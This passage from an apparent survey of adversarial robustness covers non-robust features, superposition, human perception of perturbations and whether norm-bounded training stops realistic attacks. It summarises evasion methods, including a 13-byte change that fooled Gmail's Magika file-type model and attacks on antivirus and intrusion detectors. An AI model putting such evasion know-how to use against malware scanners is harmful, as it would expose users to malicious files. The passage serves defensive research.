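Too much smoothness forces a model to make mistakes. Suppose two inputs from different classes are a distance D apart, and the model must classify both correctly with a margin of m. The gap between the two class scores has to go from m to −m, a change of 2m, but it can change by at most √2LD. So L must be at least √2m/D. With L = 10 and m = 2, the model can't classify both inputs with the required margin if they are closer than about 0.28.

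Mangal and colleagues reply that in standard datasets, images of different classes are farther apart than the usual budgets require. This answers the objection for the images in those datasets, but someone can still construct an image that lies close to one of them and shows something else.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered inputs so that people saw a different class while robust models, some of them certified, kept their original answers, as with the digits in Tramèr's talk. They call these inputs invariance-based adversarial examples, and found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models worse at handling the invariance-based kind.

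A classifier can miss meaningful changes to an image if it relies on a feature that predicts the label too robustly. Imagine a dataset in which every picture of a cat has an average brightness of 0.8 and every picture of a dog 0.2. A classifier that only checks whether the average is above 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 100%. Its robust accuracy is also 100% against l_∞ changes smaller than 0.3, since no such change can move the average by 0.3. Within that limit, an attacker could fade out much of the animal or redraw it, and the classifier would give the same answer because it never used the animal's shape.

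## The case from human-like perception

A classifier can also have the opposite fault to the brightness detector's. If one corner pixel has the value 0.51 in every cat picture in a dataset and 0.49 in every dog picture, a classifier that reads only this pixel has a clean accuracy of 100%. Its robust accuracy at the usual l_∞ budget of 8/255 is zero, because an attacker can change the pixel's value by about 0.03. Nobody looking at the pictures would notice the pattern or the attack.

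If real networks partly work like this, adversarial examples are a sign that the networks tell objects apart by patterns people don't use. Robustness would then measure progress towards human abilities, as Carlini and colleagues suggested, and adversarial training might push networks towards the patterns people use.

### Useful features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the best-known case for this view. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

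$$\text{useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A non-robust feature, in their sense, is useful but not robustly useful. The corner pixel is an example, because y·f(x) is 1 on every picture but falls to about −2.1 under an attack at 8/255.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. Ilyas and colleagues propose that standard image datasets contain many non-robust features, that networks learn them because they help predict the label, and that adversarial perturbations reverse them. Nobody can list the features of CIFAR-10, so they tested the idea by rebuilding the training data.

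### Training data filtered through a robust model

One experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network adversarially with an l_2 budget of 0.5. The activations in its last layer before the output serve as its features.
2. For each training image, pick another training image at random.
3. Alter the random image over 1,000 steps of gradient descent until its features in the robust network nearly match those of the original image.
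4. Give the result the original image's label.

The random image is unrelated to the label, so any pattern that the robust network ignores should no longer predict the label. The researchers trained a new network on these images without attacks and tested it on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network.

| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
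|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from robust features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the filtered images produced a partly robust network, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. But the filter was imperfect, and against perturbations of up to 0.5 the new network had less than a third of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. Part of this gap came from the difference between rebuilt and real images. At 0.25, robust accuracy was about 62% on rebuilt test images and 48% on real ones.

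### Learning from labels that look wrong

The better-known experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, chose a wrong target class for each training image, and ran 100 steps of PGD to find a perturbation of l_2 size at most 0.5 that made the network predict that class. They then relabelled the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

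One version used randomly chosen target classes. The other always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". A network that learned from what the pictures in this second version visibly show would call cats deer and get almost nothing right on the real test set.

New networks trained on these datasets were tested on the unmodified test set with its true labels. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on random targets and 43.7% after training on shifted ones, both well above the 10% expected from guessing. The network trained on shifted labels gave the shifted answer to only 16.2% of test images. On a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%.

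The second network recognised real cats, so the patterns it had learned from "cat" perturbations must also occur in real pictures of cats. If the perturbations had exploited only accidental quirks of the first network, those patterns would mean nothing in ordinary photographs, and a second network that relied on them would do no better than chance.

A control experiment supports this reading. When the group computed the perturbations on a robust network instead, the new network trained on the shifted-label dataset learned from the images' visible content. It gave the shifted label to 65.5% of test images and the true label to 5.8%. A robust network doesn't change its answer under such small perturbations, so perturbations computed on one carry little information about the target class.

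The same idea would explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features, so an attack that reverses those features should work on all of these networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images. The architectures that learned the most from these images were also the most vulnerable to attacks computed on the original network.

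### Robustness as a prior

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed adversarial training in a simple problem with two classes. The inputs follow Gaussian distributions with mean μ for one class and −μ for the other, and both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much inputs vary within a class. The best classifier computes a weighted sum of each input, with weights Σ⁻¹μ, and predicts the class from its sign. It can therefore give a large weight to a direction with a faint signal if the inputs vary little in that direction.

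Suppose two classes differ along two independent directions, one with class means of ±1 and a variance of 1, the other with means of only ±0.1 but a variance of 0.001. The second direction is much more predictive, and the weights are 1 and 100. Using both directions gives an accuracy of about 99.95%, but an l_2 change of 0.11 can move a typical input across the decision boundary.

For small budgets, and in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, adversarial training learns the correct means but replaces Σ with

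$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ tends to fall as the budget grows. The classifier behaves as if every direction were noisier than it is. With 1/λ = 0.1, the weights in the example become about 0.84 and 0.90. It then takes a change of 0.75 to move a typical input across the boundary, but accuracy drops to about 87%.

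Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as imposing a prior, an assumption that the learner brings to the data. The assumption is that inputs close together in l_2 distance should get similar answers. People see pictures in roughly this way, but the data alone don't imply it. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon for this reason. A network that uses faint but predictive patterns is doing what its training rewarded, and the result looks like a mistake only by a human standard of similarity.

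How well this prior matches human perception depends on the norm. Sharif's user studies and Gilmer's one-pixel shift example both suggest that the match is loose.

### Replies from other researchers

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments with the original group's answers. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical, but both rebuilt the mislabelled-data experiment and found that it worked.

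Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the new networks might have learned from faint traces of visible features. A perturbation towards "cat" might make a picture slightly more cat-like in ways a person could recognise if they were stronger. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-target images using only ten provably robust features, and it scored 23.5% on the real test set. That is a substantial share of the effect, since guessing yields 10% and the full network reached 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, the result for the ImageNet subset.) On the shifted-label images, the same method scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, because the visible features there indicate the wrong class. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the shifted-label result, and Ilyas's group replied that they had designed that version to rule out leakage.

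A network can learn from wrong labels even when the images haven't been perturbed. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, briefly trained a network to 63.1% test accuracy, had it relabel the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, wrongly labelled images reached 49.7% on the real test set. Wallace also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those labels recognised 91% of real digits. He described both cases, and Ilyas's result, as distillation, in which a new model uses an old model's answers to recover what the old model had learned.

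Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this restated their own hypothesis. If the first network's perturbations had used only patterns that fail on new images, there would have been nothing useful to distil. Their shifted-label experiment also differed from Wallace's, whose labels came from a trained network and so contained information about it. The shifted labels followed a rule fixed in advance, so anything the new network learned about the true classes had to come from the altered pixels.

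Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples teach a new network nothing useful. He changed the attack to push the target network towards the wrong class while keeping ten similar networks' predictions correct. These perturbations fooled the target network 99.3% of the time at an l_2 budget of 2.5, but they transferred to a freshly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary PGD. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the new network's accuracy on the true labels was 2.8%.

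His replication with ordinary PGD also shows that the original result depends on the attack. At an l_∞ budget of 8/255, the new network predicted the true label for 23.7% of test images and the shifted label for 40.4%. It learned from the hidden patterns, but more from the visible content of the images.

Nakkiran then built a dataset with no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand l_∞ changes of up to 0.9. When a network was trained until it memorised the wrong labels, its predictions changed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. This fits Bubeck and Sellke's law, in which memorising label noise forces a function to be steep.

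Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing every bug in training wouldn't make networks robust. That weaker claim has held up well, and it is enough for the argument about human perception. But low robust accuracy doesn't show how much a network depends on patterns people can't see, because memorised noise can lower it too. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of adversarial example and calls Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights.

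The definition of a non-robust feature also has problems. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) constructed a feature that counts as useful and non-robust only because it mixes a robust pattern with a fragile, useless one. Ilyas's group replied that if all non-robust features were like this, an attack would reverse only the useless part, and the shifted-label experiment would have failed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are, since Ilyas's group extracted them from models trained on labelled data, and patterns that help such models might not help networks that learn in another way.

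Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer thought the discussion was too narrow and wanted robustness to cover many kinds of change besides small perturbations. They saw non-robust features as a special case of a familiar problem, in which models learn superficial patterns that predict the label in one dataset and fail when those patterns change. They pointed to networks that reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet using photographs that look plain grey to people because filtering has removed all but the finest detail. Researchers found those patterns without any adversary. The original group agreed, and added that further families of useful but invisible patterns would support their thesis. If such patterns exist, a network could become robust inside a norm ball and still rely on other patterns that people ignore.

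### Features that share directions

A rival explanation concerns how a network stores its features. Each layer turns an image into a list of activations, and researchers often assume that every feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. But most features are absent from most images, so a network can store many more than n of them in directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i of length 1, then reading feature j from the activations h gives

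$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from other features. It is normally small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and the attacker can change the strength of any feature by at most 0.05. Changing feature j itself moves its reading by at most 0.05, while changing the other 100 together can move it by up to 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5.

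Gorton and Lewis tested this idea, which Elhage and colleagues had raised in 2022, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. The rarer the features were in the data, the more of them the networks stored in superposition, and the more vulnerable the networks generally became to l_2 attacks. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

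The evidence from a real network is less direct, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition in one. Gorton and Lewis took versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had been trained on ImageNet with different attack budgets. For each version, they trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

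This result is consistent with both explanations. A network that has stopped using non-robust features has fewer features to store, so its superposition would fall even if interference did not cause the vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features clean and attacked images activate. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for clean images and 351 for PGD images, as they would expect if attacks exploit interference. The average was only 128 for the one-step attack, although one-step attacks also fool most ordinary networks. Despite their title, they claim only that superposition is one cause and possibly the main one.

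A newer test, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), used an artificial task in which each class has its own input values and the correct label is the class with the largest total. This made it possible to check whether a perturbation had changed the correct label. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation budget produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions the attacks worked, and the perturbations PGD found closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps between class directions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

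The experiment also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were unrelated, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 98% when strong correlations in the data forced every network into the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last layer of image classifiers to create superposition. With two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. For instance, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". However, that network's clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights,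 restored a high correlation without a narrow layer. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but haven't shown that it is necessary.

The argument from human perception depends on which explanation is right. If Ilyas's group is right, a vulnerable network relies on different features from those people use. If superposition is the main cause, the network may use much the same features as a person but make errors because those features interfere with each other. Robust accuracy would then partly measure how tightly a network packs its features, and a larger network might improve it without becoming more human-like in its perception. Both causes probably operate, and no experiment has yet measured how much each contributes in a full-sized classifier.

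### Conceptual soundness

Leino, Mangal and their colleagues connect robustness with conceptual soundness, which means, roughly, that a model reaches its answers through features that make sense for the task. A sound animal classifier would depend on features such as ears, fur and body shape. These don't change when every pixel value shifts by an amount too small to see, so a model whose answer does change can't be fully sound, because it either uses other features or combines the right ones badly.

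Local robustness is therefore necessary for conceptual soundness, provided that the ball contains no real change of content. It is not sufficient, as the brightness detector shows. Similarly, suppose one hospital treats most of the serious cases and prints a large logo on its X-rays. A classifier that diagnoses serious illness from the logo could have excellent robust accuracy, but a doctor would reject the logo as a basis for diagnosis.

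### How robust people are

The comparison with human perception assumes that people aren't fooled by the same perturbations. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone reported that people could often tell which wrong label a machine had given to an adversarial image. Dujmović and colleagues disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, where they found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly from image to image. Some of the agreement came from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial cues, and it fell nearly to chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answers. Many of these images also looked obviously strange, unlike the faintly perturbed images that first interested Szegedy's group.

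Elsayed and colleagues (2018) tested subtler changes and found that perturbations which transfer well between networks also influence people who see an image only briefly. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) extended this work. In the first experiment, 38 people saw each image briefly and chose between its true class and the class that the perturbation targeted. Their error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the same perturbation was turned upside down. The perturbation was large, up to 32 steps on the 255-step pixel scale, and may have partly hidden important details.

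Three further experiments, each with almost 400 people, removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations of 2 to 16 steps. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of a picture and had to say which looked more like, for example, a cat. In some experiments the picture showed something else. Participants chose the version that networks scored as more cat-like about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and this preference grew with the size of the perturbation.

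These results show that people can detect some of the patterns that fool networks, but not that people are vulnerable in the same way. Participants had to choose between two copies of the same picture, and could give either answer without mistaking an elephant for a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that people normally answer according to what the picture plainly shows, while the perturbation determines the network's answer. Human and machine vision may therefore differ more in how much weight they give to faint patterns than in whether they detect them.

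Perturbations computed on robust networks affect people much more than those computed on ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv and colleagues used networks adversarially trained at an l_2 budget of 3 to design changes to ordinary photographs, with l_2 sizes of up to 30. At size 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category, while changes designed with ordinary networks had very little effect. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an l_2 change of 30 would move each value by about 20 steps out of 255, which is visible but still well below the typical distance between two photographs. This is the best evidence that adversarial training moves networks closer to human perception, since the changes that sway a robust network also sway people.

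Human robustness has limits too. Ford and colleagues' geometric argument implies that anyone who sometimes misreads a noisy picture should have adversarial examples of their own, though not necessarily the same ones as a network. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues compared people with models on CIFAR-10. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 74% under AutoAttack at the usual l_∞ budget, and they extrapolated that accuracy would level off near 90% with larger networks and more data. From a small study using images that had fooled this network, they estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some attacks left pictures that no longer showed the labelled object.

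The target for a model with human-like perception is about 90% on this benchmark, and the best entry in Bunzel's 2026 snapshot of RobustBench reaches 75.28%. But the comparison favours people. AutoAttack computes its perturbations against the network being tested, whereas the people in Bartoldson's study saw images designed to fool a network. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer. The 90% is therefore only an upper bound on human robustness.

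## Whether norm-bounded training stops realistic attacks

Mangal's group expected some norm-bounded robustness to carry over to other kinds of change, while Gilmer's group saw little sign of it. Researchers can test part of this dispute by training a classifier on artificial perturbations, then attacking it with changes that a real attacker could make.

### Training on attacks that nobody could carry out

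*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports this experiment on text, network traffic and malware. The paper calls an adversarial example unrealistic if it breaks the rules of its domain. For example, a network traffic record might list the total bytes, the number of connections and the bytes per connection. The total must equal the product of the other two, but PGD changes each number separately, so no real traffic could produce the result.

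Realistic attacks are slow because they have to follow such rules. The malware attack took about 45 seconds per example, over 20,000 times as long as PGD. Defenders would save a lot of computation if they could train on unrealistic attacks instead.

The three experiments worked as follows:

- Text: a small language model classified film reviews, tweets and news stories. The researchers trained it on misspelled sentences and attacked it by replacing words with synonyms. A proofreading tool caught 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks but only 7.3% of those from one of the two synonym methods.
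- Botnet traffic: a neural network looked for signs of hijacked computers in summaries of network traffic. It trained on PGD examples and then faced an attack called FENCE, which keeps the numbers consistent with each other.
- Malware: a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified Windows programs by 24,222 features. It trained on PGD examples and then faced AIMED, which alters the program files themselves and runs them to check that they still work.

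Each classifier also had a version trained on realistic examples, for comparison. The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack, which for text is the synonym method that none of the models had trained on.

| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
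| News topics | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Training on misspellings gave between a third and just over half of the improvement that training on synonyms gave, and using four times as many misspellings didn't help further. Misspellings aren't norm-bounded perturbations, though, so only the other two tasks test norm-bounded training directly.

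On botnet traffic, norm-bounded training worked perfectly or almost perfectly (another passage of the paper gives 99.70%). This makes sense because both attacks had an l_2 budget of 12, so every change open to FENCE was also open to PGD. A model that withstands every change in the norm ball also withstands an attacker who can't leave it. This argument requires the attacker's options to lie inside the ball, which is the reverse of what the minimal-requirement argument requires.

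Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the result to the similarity of the perturbations. PGD and FENCE moved the inputs in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.97, and both relied most on the same feature, a count of bytes sent from one port. But two of the three detectors were not very good to begin with. The Neris detector scored a random botnet example above a random normal one 97.5% of the time, but the figure was 80.0% for Virut and 63.5% for Rbot, where guessing gives 50%.

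For malware, PGD and AIMED moved files in different directions (cosine similarity 0.39) and over very different distances. The researchers divided the distance each attack moved a malicious file, measured in features, by the distance to the nearest harmless file that the model classified correctly. This ratio averaged 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for AIMED. A few extreme files may dominate the AIMED average, but if it's at all representative, a larger norm bound would not solve the problem. A ball wide enough to contain AIMED's changes would also contain many harmless programs, so a classifier that labelled everything in it malware would be inaccurate.

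The hardening methods also differed. The botnet detector was trained on fresh PGD examples throughout, while the malware detector was hardened with one batch of 1,500, computed on a substitute neural network because a random forest has no gradient. Using a single batch is a weaker form of adversarial training than Mądry's. But the same procedure raised accuracy by 19 points when the batch came from AIMED, and increasing the PGD batch to 6,000 made no difference, so the choice of examples probably mattered most.

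### How far robustness carries over to other distortions

For images, researchers have mostly tested whether robustness transfers from one artificial distortion to another. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested them against 32 attacks of five types. Training on strong elastic attacks, which warp the image, made networks better at resisting strong warping and worse at resisting everything else. Training on l_2 perturbations protected slightly less against l_∞ attacks than l_∞ training did, but more against all the other types.

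Later that year the same group published a larger test, with 48 models. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), they added attacks that optimise fog, snow, compression artefacts and a stripy texture called Gabor noise. A model's score against an attack A compares its accuracy with the best that adversarial training on A itself achieved, over six distortion sizes:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{the model's accuracy under } A \text{ at size } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy from training on } A \text{, at size } \varepsilon_k}$$

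A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as models built for that attack. The last column below averages the scores for six attacks that none of these models trained on: the four new ones, warping, and l_1 perturbations. The budgets are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | l_∞ score | l_2 score | Average on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
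| l_∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| l_∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| l_∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| l_∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| l_2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Mangal's group was right that protection carries over to unseen attacks. The best l_∞ model scored three times as high on them as the ordinary model. The l_2 model did better still, but its score of 50.7 is only about half of what a defender could get by knowing the attack in advance. Fog was the only attack against which l_2 training gave no substantial gain.

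The l_∞ rows also support Gilmer's complaint about optimising the norm-bounded score. As the budget increased from 4/255 to 16/255, the l_∞ score rose by 17 points while the average on unseen attacks fell by almost five, so choosing by the l_∞ score alone would have selected the model that did worse on unseen attacks. Training on l_∞ and l_2 perturbations together doubled the computation, but its best result was 50.9, compared with 50.7 for l_2 alone.

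Other training methods also give some protection. AugMix, which mixes randomly edited copies of each training image, raised an ordinary network's average from 13.2 to 23.2 without adversarial training and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised the average from 13.4 to only 19.0.

An attacker needs only one method that works, so a model's average robustness can hide a serious weakness. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including rotations, shifts and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. The models' average robustness had improved on earlier work, but every model did worse than random guessing against the attack that was most effective on it.

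A model's robustness depends heavily on which distortions it is trained on. According to *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), training on Gabor noise also helps against norm-bounded attacks and warping, and l_1 training helps against geometric and weather effects. Training on compression artefacts reduces robustness to other attacks the most. This pattern would be hard to guess from how the distortions look.

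All of these tests use distortions that a program applies to a digital image within a set limit. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) widened the range to 23 perturbation types on six datasets, but 12 of the types are still norm-bounded attacks, and by the paper's own account a gap with the real world remains.

### What companies and attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues summed up the security industry's view in the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) recounts that they worked with people from industry and couldn't identify an attacker who had used gradients to build a real attack. This is weak evidence on its own, because a victim usually sees only that something got through, and successful attackers have no reason to publish their methods.

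Attackers' access to models is easier to study than their attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems for companies in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Outsiders could usually either query a model and see its outputs, or not reach it at all. The researchers concluded that academic work often assumes too much access, including more queries than companies would allow. But they also found that the basic assumptions behind all six attacks they examined, including evasion, hold in some deployed systems. Some attacks need few queries, so limiting queries doesn't make a system safe.

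Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities, so their sample may not represent the industry. They also asked each person about only one project, which may not involve the company's most exposed model.

They also found that company datasets often have fewer features than research datasets, which weakens the geometric case for worrying about small changes to such data. For a linear classifier with n features, Fawzi and colleagues put the gap between random and worst-case changes at a factor of about √n, which is about 388 for a full-size colour photograph but only 10 for a table with 100 columns. A fraud detector that reads such a table may still be vulnerable, but its worst case is closer to its behaviour under random noise.

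Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate how much accuracy a robust model can lose and still be worth using. If an ordinary model has accuracy A and attackers supply a share p of its inputs, the limit is Ap. With A at 95% and p at 1%, that is less than one percentage point. The calculation favours the robust model by assuming that attacks always succeed against the ordinary model and never against the robust one. Under those assumptions, the limit is the same as Goodfellow's threshold. It leaves out the cost of training.

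The result changes if an attacker's success costs more than an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved in error. An honest customer may return the money, while a criminal will have moved it abroad. Suppose each successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network gave up 7.9 points of clean accuracy for 45.8 points under attack, so it pays off once attackers supply more than

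$$p^*=\frac{7.9}{7.9+45.8\,k}$$

of the inputs. When k is 1, this is the earlier threshold of about 15%, but when k is 100 it falls to 0.17%. The general advice against robust models therefore depends on costs that each company has to estimate for itself.

Raff and colleagues then examined eight supposed real-world cases, most from a public list kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. They counted a case as real if it happened outside academia and the perpetrator meant harm, and found that the published cases often failed this test. In some, the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved the attacker's goal, or researchers carried it out and told the company.

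One team, for example, printed a pattern to wear on a hat to make face-recognition software fail. The pattern worked much less well on other models, and a large sticker on the forehead attracts the attention the wearer wants to avoid. In another case, a face-recognition company left its code and training data where anyone could download them. This would have made white-box attacks possible, but the company's basic failure was in ordinary computer security.

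The most serious case for this question was an attack on Cylance, an antivirus product. Researchers worked out from the software which strings of text it treated as signs of a legitimate program, and malicious files containing those strings passed as harmless. Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model is one of the few workable defences here, because anyone can buy the product and study it. But the attack only added material, and nothing required the additions to be small, so a norm ball would describe this attacker no better than it described Biggio's.

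For most other systems, they recommend measures outside the model, such as registering users, retraining regularly and having people check a random sample of decisions. They expect robust models to be useful mainly after a leak, or when users have the model on their own machines.

### A mail filter and a network monitor

In 2025, researchers demonstrated a case where it made sense for an attacker to compute gradients. Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages, because running every scanner on every file would take too long. A small neural network called Magika helps identify the file type, and Gmail then sends the file to a scanner for that type. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) sent malware through Gmail by making Magika mistake the file type, so that the wrong scanner examined it. They had Google's permission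 and sent the files only to themselves.

Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika, the Google model that routes files to Gmail's malware scanners, in 90% of cases. That is under 1% of the up to 1,536 bytes it reads from each file. Google had published the model and Gmail ran the same version, so outsiders had white-box access. Raff and colleagues had judged white-box evasion impractical in most businesses, partly because malware authors have simpler ways to disguise a file. In this case, fooling Magika with a standard attack was easier than fooling the scanner behind it.

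Even so, the number of bytes changed isn't a limit on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues point out that small changes matter for pictures because a person decides what a picture shows and may notice an alteration. A malicious file only has to do its damage, and changing 1,000 bytes may be no more conspicuous than changing ten. They report the count because it measures how difficult an attack is and lets them compare defences, which is a reasonable use of a norm even if attackers don't respect one.

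Their defence was designed for an attacker who doesn't know a small set of secrets. Against the defended model, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time, and Google put the defence into Gmail. The two results concern attackers with different knowledge, so they don't measure how much a norm-bounded defence would have achieved. The researchers wanted to make attacks on Magika difficult enough that Magika would no longer be the weakest part of the system, not to eliminate adversarial examples.

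A gradient attack on a detector's features is useful only if somebody can build a file that has the altered features, as *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) explains in a study of Windows malware. Magika removes this common obstacle because it reads a file's bytes directly.

Network intrusion detection is a harder target for this sort of attack because the detector sits inside an organisation's network, where outsiders normally can't inspect or query it. The attacker also controls the traffic but can't directly edit the table of statistics that the model receives. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) acknowledges that white-box access is very unrealistic here, but assumes it as a severe test.

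They trained about 2,200 configurations of a detector with one to five hidden layers and between 12 and 123 features. Attacks succeeded more often against deeper networks, and generally more often as features were added, although the success rate fell between 12 and 30 features. The linear argument that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made in 2014 predicts most of the effect of adding features, since a fixed change to every input adds up over more inputs. According to the paper, a small network with few features was more robust than deeper networks with adversarial training, and it detected ordinary attacks almost perfectly.

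The evidence isn't yet strong enough to count this against adversarial training in this field. elShehaby and Matrawy used only the fast gradient sign method, PGD and a close relative of PGD. They found that the ReLU activation function made networks much harder to attack, which could mean that the networks are robust or that their gradients are little help in finding attacks. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to distinguish these possibilities. elShehaby and Matrawy's attacks also changed the features freely, so nobody knows how many of the successful ones correspond to traffic that an intruder could send.

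### Where the change has to be small

In a few situations, somebody would object to a large change to an image. These situations come closest to the rules that Gilmer and colleagues criticised, though the norm ball fits some better than others.

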